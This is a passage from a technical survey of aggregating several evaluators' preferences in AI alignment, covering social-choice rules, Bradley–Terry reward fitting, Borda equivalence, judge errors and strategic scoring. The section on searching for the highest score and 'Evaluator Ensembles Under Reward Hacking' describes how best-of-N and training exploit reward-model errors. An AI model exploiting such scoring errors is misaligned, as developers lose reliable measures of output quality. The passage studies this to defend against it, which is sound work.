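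The researchers also tested each list for balanced justified representation by looking for groups that would have preferred a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people for the procedure's list and nine for the simple one, and a violation would have required 20 people. The test covered only five alternatives to each list, while the theorem covers all possible statements.

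A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), examines what happens when the queries return inaccurate answers. It limits the total length of the statements in the list. It describes the errors with four numbers. Predicted utilities are wrong by at most β. A generated statement, with the utility required for support lowered by δ, has at least a fraction γ of the supporters of the best statement that is no longer than a fraction μ of the permitted length.

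Under these assumptions, a group can object only if it is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and every member's utility from the assigned statement is more than 2β + δ below the threshold. For example, if β is 1, γ is 0.8 and there are no other errors, a group that would normally need 20 people needs 25, and each member's utility must be more than two rating levels below the threshold. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on 2β + δ, and that the dependence on γ and μ is close to the best possible for long lists.

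These formulas show how errors weaken the guarantee, but a developer can't calculate the guarantee for a real system without knowing the errors. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o has no guaranteed bound on any of them. β is the largest error for any person and statement, so it could be much larger than the average prediction error of 0.93. If a single prediction could be wrong by three levels on a seven-level scale, the guarantee would allow a shortfall of six levels, which is the largest possible on that scale, so it would exclude nothing.

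For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the generated list and on one another's statements. The group would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a violation. A developer choosing among AI outputs could similarly generate candidates for each evaluator and add them to the ordinary samples. This would limit the generator's agenda power without assuming that the generator can find the best possible text.

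### Ranking policies by volume

Another way to avoid depending on a sample is to compare each policy with all possible policies. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study a system that moves between states and chooses an action in each, while several agents value its actions differently. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. An agent's rank for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies the agent likes less.

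These ranks don't change when an agent's zero point or unit changes. They also let the developer use voting rules that count options, even though there are infinitely many policies. For example, the volume version of the Borda count adds up the agents' ranks for each policy. Alamdari and colleagues show that some of these voting rules are computationally hard and use integer programming to apply them in practice.

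For a single prompt, the policies are just the lotteries over its outputs. In the running example, this gives the following fractions.

| Output | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 2.02 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B narrowly beats A and also belongs to the proportional veto core, a fairness condition under which a group containing a fraction x of the agents can veto about a fraction x of the policies. A group can block a policy if its members all prefer more than 1 − x of the space to it. Evaluator 3 can block A because it prefers every other lottery to A. It can't block B because it prefers only 64% of lotteries to B and would need more than two thirds. Alamdari and colleagues show that some policy always satisfies a slightly relaxed version of this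 condition and that an algorithm can find one efficiently.

Volume depends on how we describe the policies, even though it favours no agent. If the list of possible outputs contains A twice, lotteries drawn uniformly from the new space give A more probability on average. The evaluators' fractions for B become 0.95, 0.42 and 0.61, which sum to 1.98, so A now beats B. The method therefore still has the clone problem, even though it considers every lottery.

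A uniform measure is even less suitable for the space of all texts. Nearly every string of a few hundred characters is gibberish, so every evaluator would rank any readable answer above almost all other strings, and the ranks would hardly distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. A developer could instead sample from the generator and, for each evaluator, rank an output by the fraction of samples that the evaluator likes less. With 400 independent samples, the standard error of this fraction is at most 2.5 percentage points, and one terrible sample such as E changes it by only a quarter of a point. But if the generator writes A more often than other outputs, this would affect the ranks much as extra copies of A do.

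## When the utilities are learned from comparisons

Evaluators usually pick the better of two outputs instead of reporting utilities. A developer can fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each evaluator's comparisons and use the fitted scores as utilities, or pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single model. Separate models don't determine the zero point or unit of each evaluator's utilities. Pooling makes these unnecessary, but only because fitting the single model amounts to treating the comparisons as votes.

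### What one evaluator's comparisons identify

Suppose evaluator i has utility function uᵢ and picks y over y′ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−ηᵢ(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′)))).

The number ηᵢ measures how consistently the evaluator answers. At 0 it picks at random, and at very large values it almost always picks the output it values more. Rearranging the formula gives

log(P / (1 − P)) = ηᵢ(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′)).

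With unlimited comparisons, we could learn P exactly, and so the right-hand side, but nothing more. The zero point of the utilities therefore stays arbitrary, and it can differ between prompts because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. Doubling the utilities and halving ηᵢ also leaves P unchanged. Standard practice is to set ηᵢ to 1 for everyone, so any differences in consistency affect the scale of the fitted scores.

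For example, suppose two evaluators care equally about the choice between outputs P and Q but want opposite results. One answers carefully and picks P 95% of the time. The other answers hastily and picks Q 75% of the time. Their fitted score differences are 2.94 and 1.10, so the raw sum selects P, and the careful evaluator has 2.7 times the influence of the hasty one. In the running example, the raw sum would select B instead of A if evaluator 3 kept the same preferences but answered 1.7 times as consistently.

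A perfectly consistent evaluator, such as a model judge that always gives the same answer to a given comparison, produces infinite log-odds. No finite scores fit best, so the size of the scores depends on whatever limit or penalty the developer puts on large rewards. The answers also give only a ranking, because a Bradley–Terry model uses the evaluator's inconsistency to estimate the relative sizes of the gaps between outputs.

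Range normalisation removes ηᵢ if it is the same for all of an evaluator's comparisons. If the evaluator checks facts carefully but judges style carelessly, ηᵢ varies, and no single rescaling corrects the fitted gaps. A constant ηᵢ doesn't change which candidate has the highest Nash product either, but the product requires a zero point, which comparisons between candidates don't supply.

### Supplying a zero point

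Adding the same constant to everybody's scores is one way to make the product computable. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a constant C₀ large enough to make every possible reward positive. They note that C₀ doesn't affect the comparisons but can change which policy has the highest Nash welfare.

The running example shows this if we treat its raw scores as fitted Bradley–Terry scores. When C₀ is 3, B wins with a product of about 200, against 134 for C and 104 for A. When C₀ is 20, A wins with 13,500 to B's 13,301. As C₀ grows, the product behaves more like the raw sum, and the winner changes from B to A at about 12.6. A developer can't use comparisons between the four candidates to decide whether C₀ should be above or below 12.6.

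Annotators can supply the zero themselves if they may reject every candidate. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on choices of this kind. They give rejection a reward of 0, so the probability of choosing candidate y from a list is

exp(R(y)) / (1 + Σ exp(R(z))), summing over the candidates z in the list.

R(y) is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing y to the probability of rejecting everything. If annotators choose one response 50% of the time, choose another 30% of the time and reject both 20% of the time, the rewards are log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92 and log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41. A positive reward means that annotators would on average accept the response. The standard for acceptance can vary with the prompt, since people may tolerate a small error in a story but not in a factual answer.

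With one such model per evaluator, R could serve as the gain in a Nash product, with rejection as the disagreement point. The unit of R still depends on how consistently the evaluator answers, but changing the unit doesn't change which output has the highest product.

It is easy to shift the zero by mistake when preparing the data. Rho and Lee warn against balancing a dataset so that rejections are as common as choices. If annotators reject everything 20% of the time and a developer resamples the data to make this 50%, the fitted rewards all fall by log 4 ≈ 1.39, so a response with a true reward of 1 appears unacceptable. Near-copies also lower the fitted rewards. A response that annotators accept half the time has a reward of 0. If they see it beside an exact copy, they presumably still reject both half the time and choose each copy a quarter of the time, which gives a reward of log(0.25/0.5)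 ≈ −0.69.

In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that best-of-N returned more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Generating responses in small batches, and returning one only if its reward passed a threshold, reduced these failures by 70%. The experiments used a single reward for the sentiment of film reviews, so they support using the rejection option to measure acceptability but don't test it for combining evaluators.

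A fixed reference output, such as a standard refusal, can serve the same purpose with ordinary pairwise comparisons. Each evaluator compares some candidates with the reference y⁰, and its gain from y is r(y) − r(y⁰). The reference should not be too bad, because large gains are hard to estimate from comparisons. An output that beats the reference 99% of the time has a gain of 4.6, and one that beats it 99.9% of the time has a gain of 6.9, but their expected wins in a thousand comparisons differ by only about nine.

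### Learning several parties' rewards together

Fitting a separate model to each evaluator takes a lot of data. Zhong and colleagues reduce this by assuming that the evaluators, whom they call parties, have related preferences. A party may be one person or a group whose members answer on its behalf, and every comparison is labeled with the party that made it.

In the model, each response has d known features, and a party's reward is a weighted sum of these features plus C₀. The parties' weights differ, but all lie in a space of only r dimensions. For example, thousands of features might matter to people only through how accurate, polite and brief they make a response, with each party weighing those three qualities differently. The data from all parties then help identify the three qualities, and each party's own data only have to determine its three weights.

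The method fits all the parties' rewards at once and calculates how wrong each could plausibly be. It then chooses a policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable plausible rewards. This caution protects against a policy that looks good only because the data contain few comparisons like it. With n comparisons per party and M parties, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best by at most a constant times

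K √[(r² + d r² (log d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n],

with probability at least 1 − δ. K measures how poorly the comparisons cover the kinds of response that the best policy gives.

Suppose d is 1,000, r is 3, M is 1,000 and δ is 0.05. The quantity in the inner brackets is then about 80, compared with about 1,000 if each party were fitted separately. These figures ignore constants, so they only suggest that sharing could reduce the data needed roughly tenfold. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. The proof also requires the parties' preferences to vary enough to reveal all r dimensions.

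The same bound holds for the average of the parties' utilities and for the minimum, although Zhong and colleagues do not address leximin's tie-breaking. They conclude that the choice of welfare function mainly determines which social goal the system pursues and has little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn. They also prove that the Nash policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy is at least as good for every party while multiplying one party's utility by 1 + τ. Here τ is on the order of M times the bound above, so with many parties the guarantee is weak unless n is very large.

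All of these results take the zero point and units as given. They assume that every party has the same C₀ and the same consistency, so the fitted score differences count as differences in utility. If some parties answer more carefully than others, the average will give them extra weight even though the method learns their scores accurately, so more data can't correct this.

### Pooling comparisons is a Borda count

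The usual practice is to discard the labels and fit one reward to everybody's comparisons. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which this fails to identify a compromise. Half the population gives responses X, Y and Z utilities of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Each response wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so a pooled model gives all three the same reward. Fitting a separate model to each group shows that Y gives both groups ½, and Y has the highest Nash product whatever C₀ is. A utilitarian would lose nothing by pooling here, because the two groups' utilities sum to 1 for every response.

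With unlimited data and a separate adjustable reward for every response, pooling is equivalent to a classical voting rule. Let q(z) be the probability that response z appears as one side of a comparison, and let P(y ≻ z) be the fraction of answers that favour y over z. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against a randomly drawn response:

Borda(y) = Σ q(z)P(y ≻ z), summing over z and counting y against itself as a tie.

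The proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out, takes only a few steps. Write s(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Training minimises

L(r) = −Σ q(y)q(z)P(y ≻ z) log s(r(y) − r(z)), summing over all pairs.

The derivative of L with respect to the reward r(y) is

q(y) Σ q(z)[s(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum this is zero, so

Borda(y) = Σ q(z)s(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases as r(y) increases. One response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof does not assume that the evaluators agree or that a Bradley–Terry model describes them. Ernst Zermelo found the last equation in 1929 while studying tournament results.

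A Borda count rewards broad acceptability and can overrule a majority. If 60% of evaluators rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, then X wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. Y wins 40% against X but 100% against Z, for an average of 70%, so the pooled model ranks Y first. Halpern and colleagues mention the criticism that a Borda count favours bland responses over ones that some people love and others hate. They add that many developers first replace the answers for each pair with the majority's choice. A reward fitted to those labels ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by a majority, which is the Copeland rule. With the rankings in the running example, evaluator 3 would then have no influence.

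Pooling also limits how much an evaluator can gain by being consistent. The table shows each output's average win rate against the other three, using the running example's scores as the evaluators' Bradley–Terry scores.

| Output | Original scores | Evaluator 3 five times as consistent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.36 |

A wins in both cases. Adding separately fitted scores would select D in the second case, because evaluator 3's scores would be five times as large. In a pooled fit, an evaluator can contribute at most one vote to each comparison. When all the score differences are small, s(t) is close to ½ + t/4, and ranking by win rate is nearly the same as ranking by the sum of the scores. As the differences grow, the result approaches a count of votes.

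### How a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference

If every evaluator ranks y above y′, then y does at least as well as y′ against every other response and wins their direct comparison. So y has a higher Borda score, and an unrestricted reward therefore respects unanimous preferences. A real reward model can't set each response's reward separately, because the same parameters determine all of them.

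*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can make a fitted reward reverse a preference that everyone shares. The paper studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. Its example has three responses, P, Q and R, and a near-copy of each. In the table, ε and h are small positive numbers, and the last column gives the rewards for feature weights of (0.47, 0).

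| Response | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 0.94 |
| P′ | (2 − ε, 1) | 0.94 − 0.47ε |
| Q | (1, 1) | 0.47 |
| Q′ | (1 − ε, 1) | 0.47 − 0.47ε |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 |
| R′ | (−ε, hε) | −0.47ε |

Suppose two thirds of the evaluators rank the responses P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R and the rest rank them R′, R, Q′, Q, P′, P. Everyone prefers R′ to R. With only P, Q and R, the win rates are symmetric around Q, so the best rewards are equally spaced, about 0.47 apart. Only feature weights of (0.47, 0) produce these rewards. Adding the near-copies P′, Q′ and R′ repeats the same disagreements at almost the same positions, so the best weights barely move if ε is small enough. The fitted reward therefore ranks R′ below R.

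The evaluators' own preferences are linear too. The published proof gives the majority's feature weights as (1, 1), which would rank R above R′, but weights of (1, 2/h) produce the stated ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* also notes that the proof contains a correctable incorrect value. Ge and colleagues prove that the failure occurs for a wide class of convex training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. They also show that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair violates unanimity in some case.

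Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the feature weights. The limit arises when evaluators disagree, because large reward differences make the losing side's answers very improbable, which raises the loss. Within this limit, training chooses the weights that reduce the loss most, even if this gets some comparisons wrong. Their simplest example has a single evaluator and weights of fixed length. The evaluator ranks three responses, with features (1, 0) first, (−ε, ε) second and (0, 0) last. Two of the three comparisons involve the response at (1, 0), which is far from the others, so the best weights are close to (1, 0). These weights reverse the remaining comparison, but its two responses are so close together that the mistake adds almost nothing to the loss.

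Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree. For degree k, they place k(k + 1) + 2 responses so that only one polynomial of that degree gives the best rewards, and that polynomial gives the higher reward to the worse of two neighbouring responses, even though every evaluator agrees which is better. For a cubic, this construction uses 14 responses. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. This result holds for any fixed width of at least two, with a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. Three evaluators with linear preferences are enough in both cases.

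These are worst cases, in which the responses are chosen after the model's size is fixed. They show that greater flexibility alone can't guarantee that a model will preserve unanimous preferences on every dataset. A large network trained on a modest dataset may be flexible enough to rank all its training responses correctly, so these cases don't show that it would reverse unanimous preferences.

### Repairing the failure

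Ge and colleagues' own fix is to replace training with a voting rule. The candidates for first place are the responses that some linear reward can rank first without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule picks the candidate that beats the most other responses in majority votes, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. It respects unanimous preferences, and it returns the majority's ranking whenever there is one and a linear reward can produce it. But it requires each evaluator's own ranking to come from a reward that is linear in the features.

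Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and change the data instead. They prove that linear rewards respect unanimity in an idealised setting where the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. For the Bradley–Terry loss, a short calculation shows why. Suppose evaluator i has feature weights vᵢ, and let x be the fitted reward of the response it picks minus that of the other. The loss from this answer is

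log(1 + exp(−x)) = −x/2 + log(exp(x/2) + exp(−x/2)).

The last term is the same whichever response the evaluator picks. Averaged over all directions, it depends only on the length of the fitted weights. The term −x/2 therefore determines their direction, and by symmetry it is smallest when they point along

Σ vᵢ / |vᵢ|.

The fitted reward is thus a sum of the evaluators' utilities, each scaled to the same length. If every evaluator prefers one response to another, that response also gets the higher fitted reward, even for responses that were not in the training data. The result also implies that choosing the comparisons can normalise the evaluators' scales. Like other sums, however, the fitted reward can go against a majority, as Hollender and Kraiczy show for this setting.

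Real comparisons are far from uniform. Responses to a prompt differ much more in some ways than in others, and a developer can't easily write a text that differs from another in an arbitrary direction. Reweighting the available comparisons could bring the data closer to the ideal, but the theorem doesn't establish how close the data needs to be.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* measures how much linear rewards must be corrected to satisfy the axioms on whatever data the developer has. It gives each response a linear reward plus an individual correction, called slack. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that ranks every unanimous pair correctly by at least a fixed margin. The same method works for majority preferences, after removing enough of them to break any cycles. For m responses, the total slack never needs to exceed the margin times m²/4, because we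 could ignore the features and space the rewards one margin apart around the middle response. Some cases require at least half of this amount.

The program calculates the slack only for responses in the data, so the slack can't help with a new response. The researchers therefore also tested a version that adds a penalty for each comparison the linear part fails to satisfy by the margin. They used statements from the Habermas Machine's experiments, in which five people ranked four generated statements on each question. A sample of 500 questions gave 2,000 statements, each with 768 features. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the linear part reversed, averaged over repeated samples.

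| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 |
| Least slack with penalty | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 |
| Bradley–Terry | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 |

The Bradley–Terry reward reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, so the failure also occurs outside artificial constructions. The total slack was also small. For the first method, it was about 0.002 across 2,000 statements, which is about 200 times the margin.

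The comparison between methods is less informative. The researchers counted reversals on the same preferences they used for fitting, and 500 questions with four statements each contain at most 3,000 pairs. A linear program with 768 adjustable weights, fitted directly to satisfy those pairs, should do well on them. This test doesn't measure whether it would rank new statements better than the Bradley–Terry reward.

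### Distortion

Even a rule that respects every unanimous preference can choose badly, because comparisons don't record how strongly evaluators prefer one output to another. Suppose 51 evaluators value each of two outputs at about 0.5 but slightly prefer the first, while another 49 value the first at 0 and the second at 1. A majority vote selects the first output, even though its total utility is about 25.5, roughly a third of the second's 74.5. A rule's distortion is the ratio of the best available total to the total the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with the evaluators' comparisons.

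Distortion can be much larger with more outputs. If each evaluator's utilities for m outputs are non-negative and add up to 1, the best rule that returns a single output has distortion proportional to m², and the best lottery has distortion proportional to √m. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) argues that such bounds are of little use for language models, which have an enormous number of possible responses. The paper assumes that utilities are linear in d non-negative features, where each response's features add up to 1, as do each evaluator's weights. The best lottery's distortion is then proportional to √d, however many responses there are. For a single output, the paper gives a rule whose distortion is at most proportional to d³ and shows that any rule's distortion must grow at least in proportion to d².

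Adding duplicates of a response doesn't weaken these bounds, but they are still loose. With 768 features, √d is about 28, so in the worst case even the optimal lottery might achieve only a few percent of the best total. Both kinds of bound also measure loss by a sum of normalised utilities, so they matter most to a developer who wants to maximise that sum.

The results above assume that evaluators always pick the output they value more. Inconsistent answers contain more information, because answers vary more when the choice is close. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang for evaluators who follow a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1 and a shared consistency η. If each evaluator makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion much below η/2 when η is large, and a maximal lottery achieves this limit. The Borda winner, which a pooled reward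 model would select, has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most proportional to η². Training a model towards a maximal lottery is called Nash learning from human feedback, after the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and does not maximise the Nash product.

One comparison from each person isn't enough to maximise the Nash product, even approximately. Halpern and colleagues consider a response that gives everybody a utility of 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The utilities have equal sums, but the first response has the higher product. If each person compares the two once, half pick each response, as would happen if everyone were indifferent. They report that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to work out how common each kind of preference is in the population. The developer could then maximise any welfare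 function, provided the model of preferences also fixes the utilities' zero point.

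## Errors, heavy search and strategic scoring

The theorems that support the sum and the Nash product take every evaluator's utilities as given. Real scores contain errors, and a system that searches many candidates tends to pick those with errors that raise their scores. An evaluator who knows how the scores are combined may also score insincerely to influence the choice.

### Errors near zero

Suppose an evaluator's normalised utility for an output is 0.05, and the system measures it with an error of 0.05. A negative error reduces the output's product of utilities to zero and a positive error doubles it, while the sum changes by only 0.05 either way. In general, an error of e in a utility of g changes the product by a fraction e/g, so the same error has a larger proportional effect when the utility is smaller.

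The sum can also be more fragile than the product. In the running example, A's sum is only 0.1 above B's, so an error slightly larger than 0.1 in one normalised score can change the sum's choice. Changing the product's choice takes an error of at least 0.19, which would lower evaluator 3's utility for B from 0.4 to 0.21 and let C win.

Errors proportional to the utilities are less of a problem than errors of a fixed size. *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization* (2022), a paper on dividing goods, makes this point about the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n utilities). If every person's utility is within 1% of its best value, so is the geometric mean. Fixed errors have no such simple guarantee. If two evaluators gain 1 and 0, an error of 0.01 in the second gain raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.1.

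Utilities near zero also make the Nash product harder to estimate for a whole population. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) estimates the average logarithm of people's utilities from the averages of their utilities, squared utilities, cubed utilities and so on, which statisticians call moments. If all utilities lie between a and b, the first k moments give an error of at most

(√r − 1)/(k + 1) × ((√r − 1)/(√r + 1))ᵏ, where r = b/a.

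The printed theorem defines r as a/b, but the proof needs b/a. If the highest utility is 1 and the lowest is 0.25, two moments bring this bound below 0.1. A lowest utility of 0.01 requires 11 moments, and 0.0001 requires 110. The paper's bound on the number of people needed grows exponentially with k, while the average utility needs only the first moment. A better method might need less data, but the logarithm's steepness near zero will make the problem harder for any method.

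### Errors in utilities and drift in weights

A single language model often judges an output on behalf of several people at once. It then has to estimate how well the output serves each person and decide how much each person counts. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, separate the errors in these two tasks. They write the judge's score as

Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε,

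where wᵢ is the intended weight on person i, uᵢ is that person's true utility, ηᵢ is drift in the weight, δᵢ is the error in the estimated utility and ε is any remaining noise. If the three kinds of error are independent and average zero, and the δᵢ are independent of one another, the variance of the score is

Σ wᵢ²Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢuᵢ) + Σ Var(ηᵢ)Var(δᵢ) + Var(ε).

The weights always add up to 1, so their drifts cancel if everyone is equally satisfied. If each weight drifts with the same variance s², and every pair of drifts has the same covariance, then

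Var(Σ ηᵢuᵢ) = n²/(n − 1) × s² × V,

where V is the variance of utilities between people. Drift therefore does most harm to the scores of outputs that please some people and not others.

In the running example, suppose a judge means to weight the three evaluators equally, but each weight drifts with a standard deviation of 0.022, about what Zheng and colleagues measured for groups of three. This drift alone gives A's score a standard deviation of 0.022, B's 0.010 and C's 0.001. A's weighted average is 0.033 above B's, so if the drifts are normally distributed and independent for the two outputs, B scores higher than A about 8% of the time.

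To measure these errors, the researchers took 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people. They made 55 versions of each, changing the wording or order but not the itinerary or how well it met anyone's needs. Three judge models then scored the versions from 1 to 10. For plans of medium and high quality, the variance in scores between versions rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. Changing the order in which one plan discussed three travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5. For bad plans, the variance fell with group size, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

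The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash report a separate weight and satisfaction score for each traveller. Drift in the weights explained 2% to 7% of the variance, so errors in the satisfaction scores were a much larger problem on average. But with eight travellers, drift moved a score by 14% of a standard deviation on average, and by about 38% or more in one case out of twenty. Shifts of this size could reorder candidates with close scores.

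Such errors also affect training with GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above their group's average. Suppose the errors have the same variance as the true differences between the eight responses in a group. By the researchers' formula, a response one standard deviation better than average then has about a 14% chance of scoring below average, in which case training makes it less likely.

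Their remedy, DecompR, sets the weights before the judge sees any candidates and scores each person's utility separately. People whose requirements are harder to satisfy get larger weights. The researchers used this reward and three others to train a 30-billion-parameter model, then tested the results on 650 travel tasks, where higher scores are better.

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
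|---|---|---|
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |
| Single overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.11 |

DecompR was the only reward that improved both measures, but the results don't show that fixing the weights caused the improvement. DecompR also used tool-verified facts and automatic checks of the travellers' constraints, and the researchers did not train a version with equal weights. In the scoring experiment, fixed weights reduced the variance for groups of eight from 0.96 to 0.75, and equal weights reduced it to 0.72.

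Averaging repeated evaluations by the judge removes random drift, but the average still reflects the judge's usual weights, which may differ from those the developer intended. For the Nash product, the developer could use fixed weights as exponents. Letting a judge choose the exponents would be riskier than letting it choose weights in a sum, because the drift would multiply differences between the logarithms of the gains, and these differences grow without limit as a gain approaches zero.

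### Searching for the highest score

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the largest error. On average, its score is about 2.5 standard deviations too high, even though the candidate is no better than the others.

Using several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse J evaluators that all try to measure the same quality. If each one's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ, the error in their mean score has variance

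σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The panel is therefore equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than 2. In the example with 100 equally good candidates, the winner's average score is too high by 2.5 standard deviations with one evaluator, 0.8 with ten independent evaluators and 1.9 with ten evaluators correlated at 0.5.

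Afrin and Shihab also bound how much quality this costs. For normally distributed errors, the selected candidate is on average worse than the best of the K candidates by at most

2√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. An error that is the same for every candidate on a prompt has no effect on the choice, so v doesn't include it. The bound grows slowly, by a factor of about 1.7 as K rises from 10 to 1,000. A larger sample also tends to contain better candidates, so a larger possible loss relative to the best one doesn't mean that further search is harmful.

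Measured correlations between the errors of language-model judges are high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

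Disagreement between evaluators cannot reveal an error they all share. If every evaluator overrates a confident but false answer by the same amount, their scores could match those for a better answer that they rate correctly. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. A developer needs outside evidence, such as answers that a program can verify. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proposes training language models to find comparisons that an evaluator gets wrong, so that people can correct them.

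In Afrin and Shihab's main test on real models, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 36.7% of the 120 test problems. Averaging the five judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. The improvement over the average result for a single judge was 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other rule tested, including taking the minimum score and weighting judges by their errors, was clearly better than the plain average. Only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the test provides little evidence about strong generators.

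Training can exploit errors more heavily than best-of-N does. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of a standard training method. It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β controls how strongly training follows the reward. Overrating a response by 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to other responses by about 1.11 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 50.

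Averaging scores makes sense when the evaluators measure the same thing, but when they represent people with different values, it amounts to choosing the sum as the aggregation rule. A developer can instead use several judges for each person, average each group's scores, and apply the Nash product to the averages. Search would still favour outputs whose scores overstate a small gain for some person, because errors in small gains change the product most.

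### Penalising disagreement

Some systems deliberately avoid outputs on which evaluators disagree. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, discuss a rule that selects the candidate with the highest

mean − λ × standard deviation

of its scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty. On the normalised scores in the running example, A wins when λ is below 0.125, B wins between 0.125 and about 0.82, and C wins above that. The results resemble those of moving from the sum to the product and then to the minimum, but the reasons for the rule are different.

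One reason is uncertainty about the mean. If the scores come from a few raters drawn from a large population, a candidate with widely varying scores could have a much lower average in the population than in the sample. Zou and colleagues show that subtracting a suitable multiple of the standard deviation protects against this. The multiple is proportional to √(log(K/δ)/n) for K candidates, n raters and an error probability of δ, so going from 4 raters to 100 divides it by five. A concern for fairness would not shrink as raters are added, because if evaluator 3 gets nothing from A, measuring this more precisely does not make it fairer.

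The penalty can also make the rule reject an output that is better for one evaluator and no worse for the others. Suppose one output gives three evaluators utilities of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. When λ is 1, the first scores 0.5 and the second about 0.44, so the rule selects the first. The sum, the Nash product and leximin would select the second.

Zou and colleagues' preferred rule avoids this problem by maximising

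−(1/β) log(average of exp(−βuᵢ)),

where a larger β gives low scores more influence. When β is 1, B wins with 0.61, ahead of A with 0.55 and C with 0.48. Raising any evaluator's score always raises this value. However, the researchers also offer versions that limit or penalise the gap between the mean and this value, and those can again reject an output because it is too good for one evaluator. Unlike the Nash product, their formula also needs the evaluators' scores to be on a common scale.

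Penalizing disagreement does not protect against errors that all the judges share. If two candidates have the same average score, the penalty ranks one that every judge overrates equally above one that only some judges overrate. Zou and colleagues' practical version measures disagreement by how much a reward model's scores vary under small changes, not by how much several people's ratings differ. They checked this measure against human disagreement, but a stable score could still hide a real conflict between groups.

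### Lying to change the winner

In the running example, evaluator 3 prefers C to B, but the Nash product selects B when gains are measured from each evaluator's worst candidate. If evaluator 3 scores B at −2 instead of its true −0.4, B's product falls to zero and C wins. Any score for B below about −1.17 is enough to make C win. If evaluator 2 responds by falsely scoring C at 1, as low as its worst candidate, every output has a product of zero and they all tie.

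The other rules are also vulnerable to strategic scoring. Under relative utilitarianism, evaluator 3 can make B beat A by scoring B above 0. Under the minimum rule, evaluator 1, which prefers B to C, can make B win instead of C by lowering its score for C from 5 to 3.
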